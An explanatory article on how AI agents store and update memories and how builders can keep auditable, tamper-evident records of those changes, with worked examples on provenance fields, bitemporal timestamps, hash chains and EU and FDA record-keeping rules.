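# Memory that learns and keeps a record of how it changed: continual learning and auditability in AI systems

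## How AI systems remember, and why learning can erase its own history

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, so the model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software supplies the earlier material. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions such as searching files, running programs and sending messages.

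Many AI agents no longer start every task from nothing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that use information from earlier sessions, such as a coding assistant that remembers a team's conventions for weeks, or a support agent that carries one customer's case across many conversations. Such agents avoid repeating work and adapt to a user without retraining, but they also fail in new ways. An old note can override fresh evidence, and a falsehood that an attacker plants in one session can influence an action long after that session ends. The survey finds that researchers have put more work into accumulating and retrieving information than into governing or repairing it.

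Anyone responsible for such an agent will want to know what the agent knew on a given day, where each item came from, what changed it and what it later affected. Auditability means that a reviewer can reconstruct and check these things from records. Accountability requires auditability and someone who must answer for the result and can correct it.

### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose an assistant helps a software team release new versions of its product, and a release fails because nobody ran the database tests. The assistant could keep the lesson in any of three places.

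An agent could write a note such as "run the database tests before every release" and save it in an external store, which may be a database, a folder of text files or a graph of linked facts. "Agent memory" means information that an agent keeps in this way, outside its weights, and reuses in later sessions. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes the usual process, in which software writes an entry during one session. In a later session, it retrieves similar entries from the store and adds them to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. In the paper's notation, the model draws its output X from a probability distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ stands for the weights and C for the context, so a retrieved note changes C but not θ.

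The software could also raise the note's strength, a number that goes up or down with use and outcomes. A store soon holds more notes than fit in the context, and strength is one way to rank them. It helps determine which notes the model sees, though it has no content of its own. Ding and colleagues trace the idea, which is older than language models, to Soar and ACT-R, two computer models of human cognition in which a fact's activation decays and governs its retrieval.

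The developers could instead train the model further, so that the lesson changes the weights. The model then behaves differently without a retrieval step, but what it has learned is hard to inspect. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, asks, "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?" Deleting the birthday is also hard, and every new fact requires another round of training. For these reasons, according to the survey, developers of most deployed agents favour external stores that people can read.

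Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, reach a similar ranking. They judge that external stores best support provenance (the record of where an item came from and what happened to it afterwards), permissions and deletion logs, while memory inside the model supports auditability and deletion least well. This ranking is the reviewers' judgement about kinds of design, not a measurement. It describes what a store can support, and many stores support less than they could.

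Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, point out that an external store of separate items either grows without bound or has to be compressed, which may discard something important, while a frozen model cannot adjust to a deep change in its surroundings. They propose that a system learn quickly through the store and occasionally, with care, distil the store's contents into the weights. If such a system also ranked its notes by strength, traces of the same bad experience could end up in the notes, their rankings and the weights. Anyone correcting the lesson later would have to find all of them.

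### Continual learning and its two failures

Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience after initial training, without starting again. Researchers have mostly studied it as a process of changing a model's weights, but it can also work without changing them. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) keeps the weights fixed and changes only an external body of text. It writes each update as S_t = U(S_{t−1}, D_t), where the update procedure U produces the new state S_t from the previous state S_{t−1} and the latest batch of data D_t.

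Catastrophic forgetting is the severe loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a neural network trains on something new. Researchers described it in 1989, and it is easy to produce on a small scale. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a language model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when they added rehearsal, which means training again on old material. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, used the copy to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and included those examples in the training. Rehearsal works less well when a model has little spare capacity. A model with six million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens (word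 fragments) could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

A model whose score drops may still have the knowledge being tested. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can bring back a lost ability, so accuracy at a single moment cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. A steady average can also hide changes, because a model that loses ten correct answers out of a hundred and gains ten others scores the same as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, with a correction for lucky guesses. Without that correction, two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% "forgetting"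 between them. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, the study found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than the older literature had led people to expect, though losses were larger for some kinds of cultural knowledge.

Stability is the ability to keep what one has learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn more. Every continual learner has to balance them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), which takes its account of the dilemma from Carpenter and Grossberg, distinguishes stability from immutability, because a system that never changes keeps its old abilities but learns nothing. Forgetting is a failure of stability. The opposite failure is loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning leaves a network less and less able to adapt. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia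 and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation and, after each full cycle, tested how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. All the models, from 5 million to 314 million weights, eventually got worse at it. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights only after the seventh. Leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, so the result is better evidence that plasticity declines than of when the decline would matter in practice.

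Researchers disagree about how deep the tension between stability and plasticity goes. Marek and colleagues doubt that the two are inherently opposed. They think the trade-off depends on whether training includes some signal to preserve the old behaviour and whether the model has spare capacity. Ding and colleagues see the same tension in external memory stores, even though the model's weights don't change.

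### What an in-place update destroys

Forgetting is about losing an ability. A system can also lose its history, and it can do that while its abilities stay perfectly intact.

Suppose the earlier note about database tests starts with a strength of 1.0. The software adds 0.2 whenever the note helps and subtracts 0.2 whenever it misleads, and each new value overwrites the old one. Today the strength is 1.4. Here are three ways it could have reached that value.

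| What happened | Arithmetic | What it means for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 1.0 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 | Promising, with hardly any testing |
| Seven successes and five failures | 1.0 + 7 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1.4 | Misleading in five cases out of twelve |
| An administrator typed in the value | 1.4 | No evidence from use at all |

A reviewer would treat these notes very differently, but their stored number is the same, and the events behind it cannot be recovered from the number because many different histories can produce the same value. The software needs only the current value to rank its notes, so a designer concerned with speed and storage has little reason to keep anything else.

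Text behaves the same way. If the software replaces "the tests take ten minutes" with "the tests take an hour", the store no longer shows that it once held the first figure, or that the assistant used that figure to plan last month's release. The update rule S_t = U(S_{t−1}, D_t) describes both cases, and it doesn't require keeping the previous state once the next one has been produced.

Weights are the extreme case of learning that erases its own history. In the simplest form of training, the weights after T steps are θ_T = θ_0 − η(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T), where θ_0 is the starting point, η is the step size and each g is the correction that one batch of examples called for. The final weights reflect only the sum of these corrections and don't preserve the individual ones. Each correction also depended on the weights at the time, so the final weights depend on the order of the batches as well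 as their contents.

This is why preventing catastrophic forgetting doesn't make a model any easier to audit. With rehearsal, the small model of Marek and colleagues could still add after learning three more tasks, but nobody can read from its final weights which examples taught it to add. Conversely, a laboratory that archived every batch of data and every intermediate version of the weights would have a detailed record of how its model changed, even if the model had forgotten nearly everything.

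### A log, an item's provenance, and an explanation

An "audit trail" for an agent may mean a log, a record of provenance, or an explanation of behaviour. A log lists events in time order. In the example, it might show that the software retrieved note 17 at 10:02 and that the assistant postponed a release at 10:03. A record of provenance would show that the model wrote note 17 on Tuesday from an error report and that an engineer reworded it on Friday. An explanation of behaviour would establish why the assistant postponed the release. Perhaps note 17 was the reason, or perhaps the user had already asked for a delay and the note made no difference.

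Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents do. They use "provenance" more broadly, for a graph of everything in a run and how the parts relate. They write that "logs answer what happened; execution graphs answer what depended on what." Software can directly record that a step used an item, but whether the step *depended* on the item, meaning it would have gone differently without it, nearly always has to be inferred. Supporting that inference requires rerunning the step without the item or tracking how information flows through the system, rather than just logging in more detail.

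An agent asked to explain its action produces more text, which is not an observation of the computation behind the action. Wang and colleagues note that the passage a model cites may have played no part in its answer, while a stored memory that did drive the action goes unmentioned. They also distinguish influence from justification, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. So a company could have a complete log, flawless provenance for every note and a fluent explanation from the agent, and still not know why the release was late.

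### The comparison with human memory

Human memory is mostly a cautionary comparison for AI systems, because recalling something can change the memory as well as strengthen it. In *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion* (Bridge and Paller, 2012), twelve people learned the positions of 180 objects on a screen. The next day they placed 120 of the objects from memory, without feedback, and on the third day they placed all 180. They placed the practised objects more accurately on day three than the unpractised ones, but 69% of the practised objects ended up nearer to the spot the person had chosen on day two than to the true one. The group was small, and an error already present before day two would shift both answers the same way, so the 69% does not isolate the effect of recall. The result still fits an in-place update, in which using a memory rewrites it and leaves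 no earlier version to check against.

People are also poor at remembering where their knowledge came from. *Monitoring what is real* summarises the "source monitoring" account in psychology, which holds that memories carry no label stating their origin. People instead infer it from features of the memory, such as whether it has sound but no pictures. In *Source memory for advertisements*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020) showed 122 students 80 statements about products, each labelled as an advertisement or as the finding of an independent testing institute. After about ten minutes of another task, the estimated chance of recognising a statement was 77 to 83%, while the chance of remembering a recognised statement's source was 2 to 37%, depending on the kind of statement and source. When memory failed, the students guessed from plausibility and attributed the less believable claims to advertising.

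A software memory store can attach a source to every note and keep every earlier version, if its designers build it to do so.

### The question

Wang and colleagues describe a tension between two needs. Agents benefit from "compact, persistent, and adaptive memory", but accountability requires a record of each memory's source, the circumstances in which the agent retrieved it, whether it is still valid, whether it conflicts with anything else, and what it influenced. A compact memory leaves out detail that a reviewer may need. Keeping everything takes more storage and annotation work, adds complexity, and exposes private information that a shorter memory would have dropped.

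The more an AI system learns, the harder its old memories may become to read, even if nobody deletes any, though this is still largely conjecture. Many memory stores file each note under a list of numbers that a neural network computes from its text, and find notes by comparing those numbers with the numbers for a query. If the network goes on learning, its way of turning text into numbers shifts, so old entries follow the old scheme while new queries follow the new one. Someone could recompute every entry after each change, but that work grows with the store and gives up much of the advantage of long-term storage, which is that it can be left alone until needed. Where the memory itself is a compressed internal representation rather than plain text, translating it into the new scheme can also alter its content.

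With more resources and better records, a builder might manage the problem that Wang and colleagues describe. The drift of representations, if it is as general as the conjecture supposes, looks more like a conflict in principle between learning and keeping a record of the past. It is not yet clear whether keeping a readable copy of the original events outside the part that learns would be enough to avoid this conflict.

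## Deciding what the record must contain

A builder who keeps a readable record of events outside the part that learns must first choose what to record. The choice is hard to correct later, because a detail that nobody wrote down at the time is usually lost. The best way to choose is to anticipate what a reviewer will ask when something goes wrong.

On Monday 2 February 2026, the release assistant from the earlier example stores a note that the database tests take ten minutes. On Tuesday 3 March the team adds more tests, and a run now takes an hour, but nobody tells the assistant. On Wednesday it plans a release with ten minutes for testing, and the release goes out late. On Friday 6 March a test engineer mentions the longer run, so the assistant updates its note and replans.

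A reviewer arrives the following Monday and needs to know what the memory held when the assistant made the first plan, where the ten-minute figure came from, and what changed it, on whose authority. The reviewer also needs to know what the figure influenced and whether anyone can undo the effects.

### From questions to fields

Ding and colleagues describe every stored item along six axes, which cover most of these questions:

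- **Authority:** who or what permits the item to influence an action.
- **Scope:** which users, tasks, tools and periods the item may serve.
- **Mutability:** whether software may revise the item, let it fade, or must leave it alone.
- **Provenance:** the item's source, its time of origin and the transformations behind it.
- **Recoverability:** whether anyone can reverse the item's effects, including the decisions it led to.
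- **Actionability:** what kind of thing the item is. It may be evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent will carry out. A wrong skill can do more damage than a wrong fact, so it needs stronger safeguards.

The content and a timestamp bring their record to eight fields. They write that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. Of the 435 works in their survey, 160 deal with mutability and only 72 with authority.

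The release example needs more than one timestamp, because the tests changed on Tuesday and the assistant found out on Friday. The sample record below, for the new figure, therefore has more than one date. It also has a seal against later editing.

| Field | Sample record | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Note 21, version 2 (log entry 3) | What did the memory hold? |
| Content | "The database tests take 60 minutes" | What did the memory hold? |
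| True from / until | 3 March 2026 / no end yet | When was it true? |
| Recorded at | 6 March 2026, 14:10 | When did the system learn it? |
| Source | Message 883, from a test engineer | Where did it come from? |
| Written by | Memory software 4.2, for the release team | Who is responsible? |
| Replaces | Version 1, "ten minutes" | What changed? |
| Authority | Team rule 5: test engineers may correct facts about tests | On whose authority? |
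| Scope | Release planning for this product | Where may it be used? |
| Kind | Evidence | What may it do? |
| Permitted changes | Replacement only, keeping old versions | How may it change? |
| Strength | 1.0 at creation | How readily will software retrieve it? |
| Uses | Entry 4: release replanned, 6 March, 14:25 | What did it influence? |
| Undo | Restore version 1; recheck every entry under "Uses" | Can anyone reverse it? |
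| Seal | Previous fingerprint 80, own fingerprint 14, signature | Has anyone altered it? |

The software could not have filled in the "Uses" row at 14:10, because the assistant had not used the note yet. It can write each later use as a new entry that points to the original, and assemble the row when a reviewer asks for it. This avoids editing the original entry in place, which the record is meant to avoid. Later replacements and changes of strength can work the same way.

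### Two clocks

*Semantics of Time-Varying Information* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1996) defines two kinds of time for a fact in a database. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when it was current in the database. A record that carries both is bitemporal. People may revise a valid time whenever they learn more, but not a transaction time, because nothing done today can change what the database held last month.

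*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives each memory entry four timestamps, a start and an end on each clock. After the engineer's message, the store would hold three rows about the tests:

| Duration | True from | True until | Recorded at | Superseded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 February | no end given | 2 February | 6 March |
| 10 minutes | 2 February | 3 March | 6 March | – |
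| 60 minutes | 3 March | no end given | 6 March | – |

The first row is what the assistant used to believe, and the other two are its corrected account. *TOKI* (2026), a design for handling contradictions in agent memory, writes a query over such a store as asof(M, t_v, t_s), which returns the rows of memory M whose periods contain both the valid time t_v and the system time t_s. With both times set to 4 March, the answer is ten minutes, which is what the assistant would have said that day. With t_v at 4 March and t_s at 9 March, the answer is an hour, which is how long the tests really took. *post-graph-rag* (2026) treats the first kind of query as the auditable one because it reconstructs "a past answer rather than a past world".

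*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that, with a single clock, a reviewer also can't tell why a value changed. Suppose the ten-minute figure had been a misreading from the start. The store would then have no second row, and the third would begin on 2 February. A single clock would still show ten minutes until 6 March and an hour afterwards, just as it does for the real history. But in the real history a correct note went out of date, whereas in this one the source was unreliable, so the reviewer should also check anything else it supplied.

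Builders differ in how strictly they implement the two clocks. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the calling software supplies the valid time and the database sets the transaction time. This division is sensible because an agent that could set its own transaction times could backdate its knowledge. The store closes old versions but never physically removes them.

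*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme. Its example traces one fact, the database behind a payments service. On day 1 the user says it is PostgreSQL 14. On day 3 an old document lists version 12. The software files this as a dispute and never retrieves it, because it ranks the user above documents as a source. On day 9 a migration log reports version 16. A question asked on day 10 about day 6 correctly returns version 14. But the software does not read dates inside messages, so it would date "we migrated last Tuesday" to the day the message arrived. In the release example it would place the slower tests on 6 March, and a reviewer asking how long they really took on 4 March would get the wrong answer.

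### A vocabulary for origins

For the fields on source and responsibility, a builder can borrow an existing standard. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or one version of a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. Agents include people and organisations as well as software, so the term is broader than in "AI agent".

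W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) follows a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. The provenance record links the chart to an activity that created it from regional totals, and links those totals to an earlier activity that used a government data set and a list of regions. Derek carried out both activities on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc., which keeps some responsibility for the work it delegated. With this record, Betty can check each input and knows whom to ask.

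In the release example, message 883 and both versions of note 21 are entities. The update is an activity that used the message and version 1 and generated version 2. The memory software is an agent acting for the release team. PROV treats every revision as a new entity and uses a separate relation to link each version to the note in general.

Under PROV, a result "was derived from" something only if that thing influenced it. Using the thing during the activity is not enough, since a painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. The standard leaves open how to establish that influence, so a "derived from" link in a memory store is someone's claim, and a reviewer will want to know who made it.

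### Support and influence

Wang and colleagues build on PROV to separate the evidence that supports a claim from the events that influenced it. They define nine relations in four families, and each family requires a different kind of check.

| Family | Relations | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Compare the contents; Invalidate also needs authority and dates |
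| Content derivation | Derive | Check whether one content is a transformation of the other |
| Causal dependence | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually, rerun the step without the item or track how information flows |
| Procedural dependence | Use, Generate, Update | Usually, read the log |

Suppose the assistant had two notes in its context when it made the first plan: the ten-minute figure, and a remark that the manager hates late releases. The log shows that the planning step used both. The first note supported allowing ten minutes for the tests, until the engineer's message invalidated it. The second was not evidence of how long tests take, but it may have pushed the assistant towards a tight schedule, and we can't tell from the log whether it did.

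Wang and colleagues also label each link by its origin, as instrumented, inferred or declared. The surrounding software emits instrumented links as it runs, while a person or a model adds inferred links afterwards. The agent itself makes declared links, for example by citing a note in its plan. Declared links are the weakest kind because a citation may not support the claim it accompanies. A finding that one agent was responsible for an outcome is normally inferred, so Wang and colleagues advise against using one accuracy score for a record that mixes logged links with judgements. Builders therefore need to store each link's type and origin.

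### Rules that every change must respect

Even a thorough record can degrade as software summarises, merges and deletes its entries. Ding and colleagues name five invariants, properties that every such operation should preserve.

- **Authority monotonicity:** an item may influence an action only under a permission that is still in force. Permission may narrow over time but must never silently widen again.
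- **Scope non-expansion:** no operation may silently extend where an item applies. Merging two customers' notes into one shared summary would break this rule.
- **Provenance preservation:** a condensed memory must keep enough of its history for someone to verify, attribute and revise it.
- **Deletion propagation:** deleting an item must also reach the summaries, cached prompts and other copies made from it.
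- **Rollback traceability:** every action must carry a link to the records that justified it.

An agent that forgets everything between tasks meets all five requirements automatically. An agent with a memory can meet the last one only if it logs which notes it uses when it acts. If the assistant did not log which notes it used on 4 March, nobody can later list the plans that relied on a bad note.

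"Undo" can mean restoring a stored value, compensating for the finished steps of a half-completed task, or reversing an effect in the outside world. The last is often impossible, as with a message that has already been sent. Only 27 of the 435 works offer any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The survey included searches specifically for work on governance, so the shortage is probably real, though the counts depend on judgements about how to classify each work.

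Rollback is arguably rare for good reason, since much of what agents store is disposable and overwriting a wrong preference takes less work than tracing its effects. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived information, but not for information that an agent keeps and that has consequences, such as credentials or lists of open commitments. So an agent may need to keep the full record for the note that sets a release schedule, but probably not for a user's preferred greeting.

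### Making a record tamper-evident

In the example so far, we have assumed that nobody edits the log afterwards. A tamper-evident record lets readers detect unauthorised changes, though it may not prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint. With a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, finding two different texts with the same fingerprint is infeasible. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint also depends on all the entries before it.

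A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Let m_i be the number of minutes in entry i, start from h_0 = 0, and compute

h_i = (7 × h_{i−1} + m_i) mod 101,

where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose that someone embarrassed by the late release later changes entry 2, so that the first plan seems to have allowed an hour. The last column recomputes the chain from the altered entry onwards.

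| Entry | Event | Original minutes | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant stores the test duration | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Assistant plans the release | 10 | 80 | 29 |
| 3 | Assistant updates the duration | 60 | 14 | 61 |
| 4 | Assistant replans the release | 60 | 57 | 83 |

A checker who reaches the altered entry 2 computes 7 × 10 + 60 = 130, which leaves 29. The log has 80, so the check fails. If the forger replaces the 80 with 29, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because 7 × 29 + 60 = 263 leaves 61 and the log has 14. The forger could go on and rewrite every fingerprint to the end. The forged chain would then be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final fingerprint, 57, would notice. For this reason the builder should regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the system. (The toy function is useless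 for real security. An entry of 111 minutes gives the same fingerprint as one of 10.)

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. If the logging service signed fingerprint 57, a forger without its private key cannot produce the service's signature for 83. A forger who controls the key can re-sign the whole chain, so the outside copy is still useful.

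To check that an old entry belongs to a chain, a reviewer has to recompute everything from that entry to the latest fingerprint. A Merkle tree makes this quicker. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four entries with fingerprints a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)), where H is the hash function. To prove that entry 3 belongs, its holder supplies the entry along with d and H(a, b), and the reviewer computes c, then H(c, d), then the root. The proof requires about log₂ n fingerprints for n entries, or 20 for a million, and the reviewer doesn't need to see the text of the other entries. MemLineage, one of the systems that Ding and colleagues survey, attaches a Merkle log to an agent's memory.

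None of these tools tests whether an entry is true. If the engineer had typed "6 minutes" by mistake, the software would have hashed and signed the false figure, and every check would have passed. A falsehood that an attacker planted through an ordinary conversation would pass too. A chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged. Even this limited protection is uncommon. The descriptions of the tracing systems that Wang and colleagues compared mention neither tamper-evidence nor signing, so a reviewer has to trust whoever holds the log. A permanent log can also conflict with a person's right to erasure.

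### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI built into certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Under the article's second paragraph, reproduced in full in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, they must allow the recording of events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or a "substantial modification" of the system, monitoring it after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. These purposes overlap with the reviewer's questions, but Article 12 does not mention hash chains, signatures or a second clock.

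The Act, as published in July 2024, also has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A recruitment tool might rank applicants, learn from which ones the company hired, and so reinforce its earlier rankings. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain.

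Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A provider who relies on this exception will need records showing that each change stayed within the description. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether a frozen model with a growing store of notes qualifies. Its behaviour still changes, so a cautious provider would assume that it qualifies.

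The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July 2026, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By that update, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. The draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has a clause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications.

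In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans to handle planned changes to medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the agency authorise such a plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make changes consistent with the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled device software, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates. It also recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. This suits a diagnostic model that its maker retrains on new scans, but it is harder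 to see how to write such a plan for an agent that stores whatever its users tell it.

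## Strengthening memories with use while keeping each change

In the sample record for note 21, strength had a single row, with the value 1.0 at creation. It will probably change more often than any other field. An engineer may correct the note's text once a year, but the software may adjust its strength every time the assistant plans a release. Whether the system keeps the earlier values depends partly on the update rule, because some rules need the past events and others need only the latest number.

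### Activation from every past use

ACT-R, one of the computer models of human cognition mentioned earlier, gives each memory a base-level activation:

B = ln(t_1^−d + t_2^−d + … + t_n^−d)

In this formula, n is the number of past uses, t_j is the time since the j-th use, and d sets how fast the effect of each use fades. Frequent use raises B because every use adds a term, and recent use raises it because the newest terms are the largest. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, proposed the sum inside the logarithm as the strength of a memory and compared its predictions with five experiments, in which people had up to 240 practice trials. Lebiere and Best (2009), in *Balancing Long-Term Reinforcement and Short-Term Inhibition*, give the formula with the logarithm.

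The formula has a price. As Petrov (2006), in *Computationally Efficient Approximation of the Base-Level Learning Equation in ACT-R*, points out, it takes a lot of memory and computing time. A common approximation needs only the number of uses n and the memory's age L:

B ≈ ln(n / (1 − d)) − d ln L

The approximation assumes the uses were spread evenly over the memory's life, so an integral can replace the sum. The integral (n/L) ∫ t^−d dt from 0 to L equals nL^−d / (1 − d), and the approximation is the logarithm of that. Here are both formulas with d = 0.5 for two memories, each 16 time units old.

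| Three uses | Exact formula | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 16 units ago | ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.56 | ln 6 − 0.5 ln 16 = 0.41 |
| All about 16 units ago | ln(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = −0.29 | ln 6 − 0.5 ln 16 = 0.41 |

The assistant used the first memory a moment ago and hasn't used the second since the day it was stored, but the approximation gives them the same activation. Petrov notes that the approximation leaves out the temporary boost after each use, and offers an improved version that includes it. Fisher, Houpt and Gunzelmann (2018), in *A Comparison of Approximations for Base-Level Activation in ACT-R*, found that faster decay can also make a memory stronger under the approximation. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example increases the activation from 0.41 to 0.91. They recommend a hybrid approximation that can run as fast and handles unevenly spaced uses better.

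The exact formula is useful to a reviewer because software can't calculate a memory's new activation from its previous activation alone. For example, a memory used once, 0.33 units ago, has the same activation, 0.56, as the memory with three uses. Ten units later, if neither has been used again, the first has fallen to −1.17 and the second only to −0.27. The software therefore has to keep the times of use, and with those times anyone can work out the activation on any past date. The approximation saves space by discarding them. A builder who needs the speed can still rank memories with the approximation and keep the times in a log.

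Some recent agent memories borrow from ACT-R. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) combines the exact formula with a forgetting curve, and moves a memory to a "pending-forget" state once its activation drops below a threshold. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a count of "qualified" successful uses and the time since a qualifying event, so retrieval alone does not strengthen a memory. Its retrieval score adds several other terms, including relevance to the query and a penalty for stale or contradicted items, and the design requires each term's contribution to remain auditable. This requirement is useful because two notes can reach the same score for quite different reasons, which a log of the total alone would not show.

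### Rules that overwrite the old value

Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the connection between things that are active together. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HeLa-Mem*, apply it to pairs of memories. Their software stores each turn of a conversation as a point in a graph and updates the weight of the link between two turns as follows:

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + η × (1 if the software retrieved both turns, otherwise 0)

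The learning rate η is 0.02. The paper gives the decay rate λ as 0.995, but this must be the fraction of a link's strength that remains after each step. If links lost 99.5% of their strength at each step, even the busiest would stay near 0.02, and the paper reports one of about 0.52. On this reading, a link that starts at zero reaches 0.52 after 28 joint retrievals in a row, though many longer histories with idle stretches would also produce that value.

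In the paper's example, a user asks where they first met the person who influenced their choice of career. The software matches the question to a turn about career advice, then follows the link from there to an earlier turn about a conference, which it would otherwise have missed. To understand why the conference turn came up, a reviewer would need to know how the link got its weight. Zhu and colleagues describe no history of weights, so each update apparently replaces the last. The software does keep links from each summary to the conversation turns behind it, which lets a reviewer trace the summary's content but not the changes in its ranking.

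The software also removes a turn if its links are weak, it has been inactive for long enough, and nothing has accessed it recently. Removal deletes the content as well as the weight. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, scores in all four reported categories were slightly higher with removal switched off. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the conversations being only about 300 turns long, and expect removal to matter in larger stores.

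Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, starts instead from the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the nineteenth century. Retention R falls with the time t since the last access, and a larger strength S slows the fall:

R = e^(−t/S)

S = α ln(1 + accesses) + β × importance + γ × confirmations + δ × emotional salience

S also has a fixed minimum. The software can compute today's strength from today's counts, but not last month's strength, because the counts don't show when each access happened. Bhardwaj writes that "full audit trails log every memory operation", but doesn't say whether those trails hold the earlier values. A reviewer could rebuild the old strengths if the trails record the time and type of every access, but not if they record only that an update took place.

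As retention falls, the design also cuts the precision of the numbers that represent a memory's meaning from 32 bits to 8, then 4, then 2, although the current release of the software keeps full precision by default. A memory counts as forgotten when its retention is 0.05 or less. Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts over 30 days. Facts accessed once, on the first day, had a strength of 1.69 hours, which puts them below the threshold after about five hours, and the software deleted them. The release assistant stored its ten-minute figure on 2 February and used it on 4 March, so under these settings the note would have needed regular use in between to survive.

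Memories from distrusted sources fade up to three times faster. This makes sense for ranking, but a reviewer most needs to read these memories after an attack.

*CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) illustrates how a rule that deletes no memories can still erase the differences between their histories. Each round multiplies every weight by 0.99 and adds 0.2 to the weights of memories that match the query, up to a maximum of 1. After 20 rounds, memories that had matched queries had weights between 0.92 and 1.0, while those that had never matched had a weight of 0.818, or 0.99^20. If one of the unmatched memories matched the next query, its weight would rise to 1.01 and be capped at 1.0, the same as that of a memory that had matched all 21 queries. In a longer test with up to 76 memories and 100 rounds, the average gap between used and unused memories was only 0.039, and ranking by weight improved retrieval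 precision by 0.008. The memories and queries were synthetic, so the gain could be larger in real use, but on this evidence the current weight, which systems overwrite at each update, is of little use by itself.

### Computing strength from a log

The general remedy is to log the events and calculate strength from them. When the assistant uses a note and later learns how the task went, the software appends an entry recording which note was used, the time, the outcome and who judged it. The strength at time T is then a function of all the entries up to T and the version of the rule in force. The software can store the current value for convenience, but it can always delete that value and recalculate it from the log. A reviewer can also distinguish the three histories in the earlier example that all ended at 1.4.

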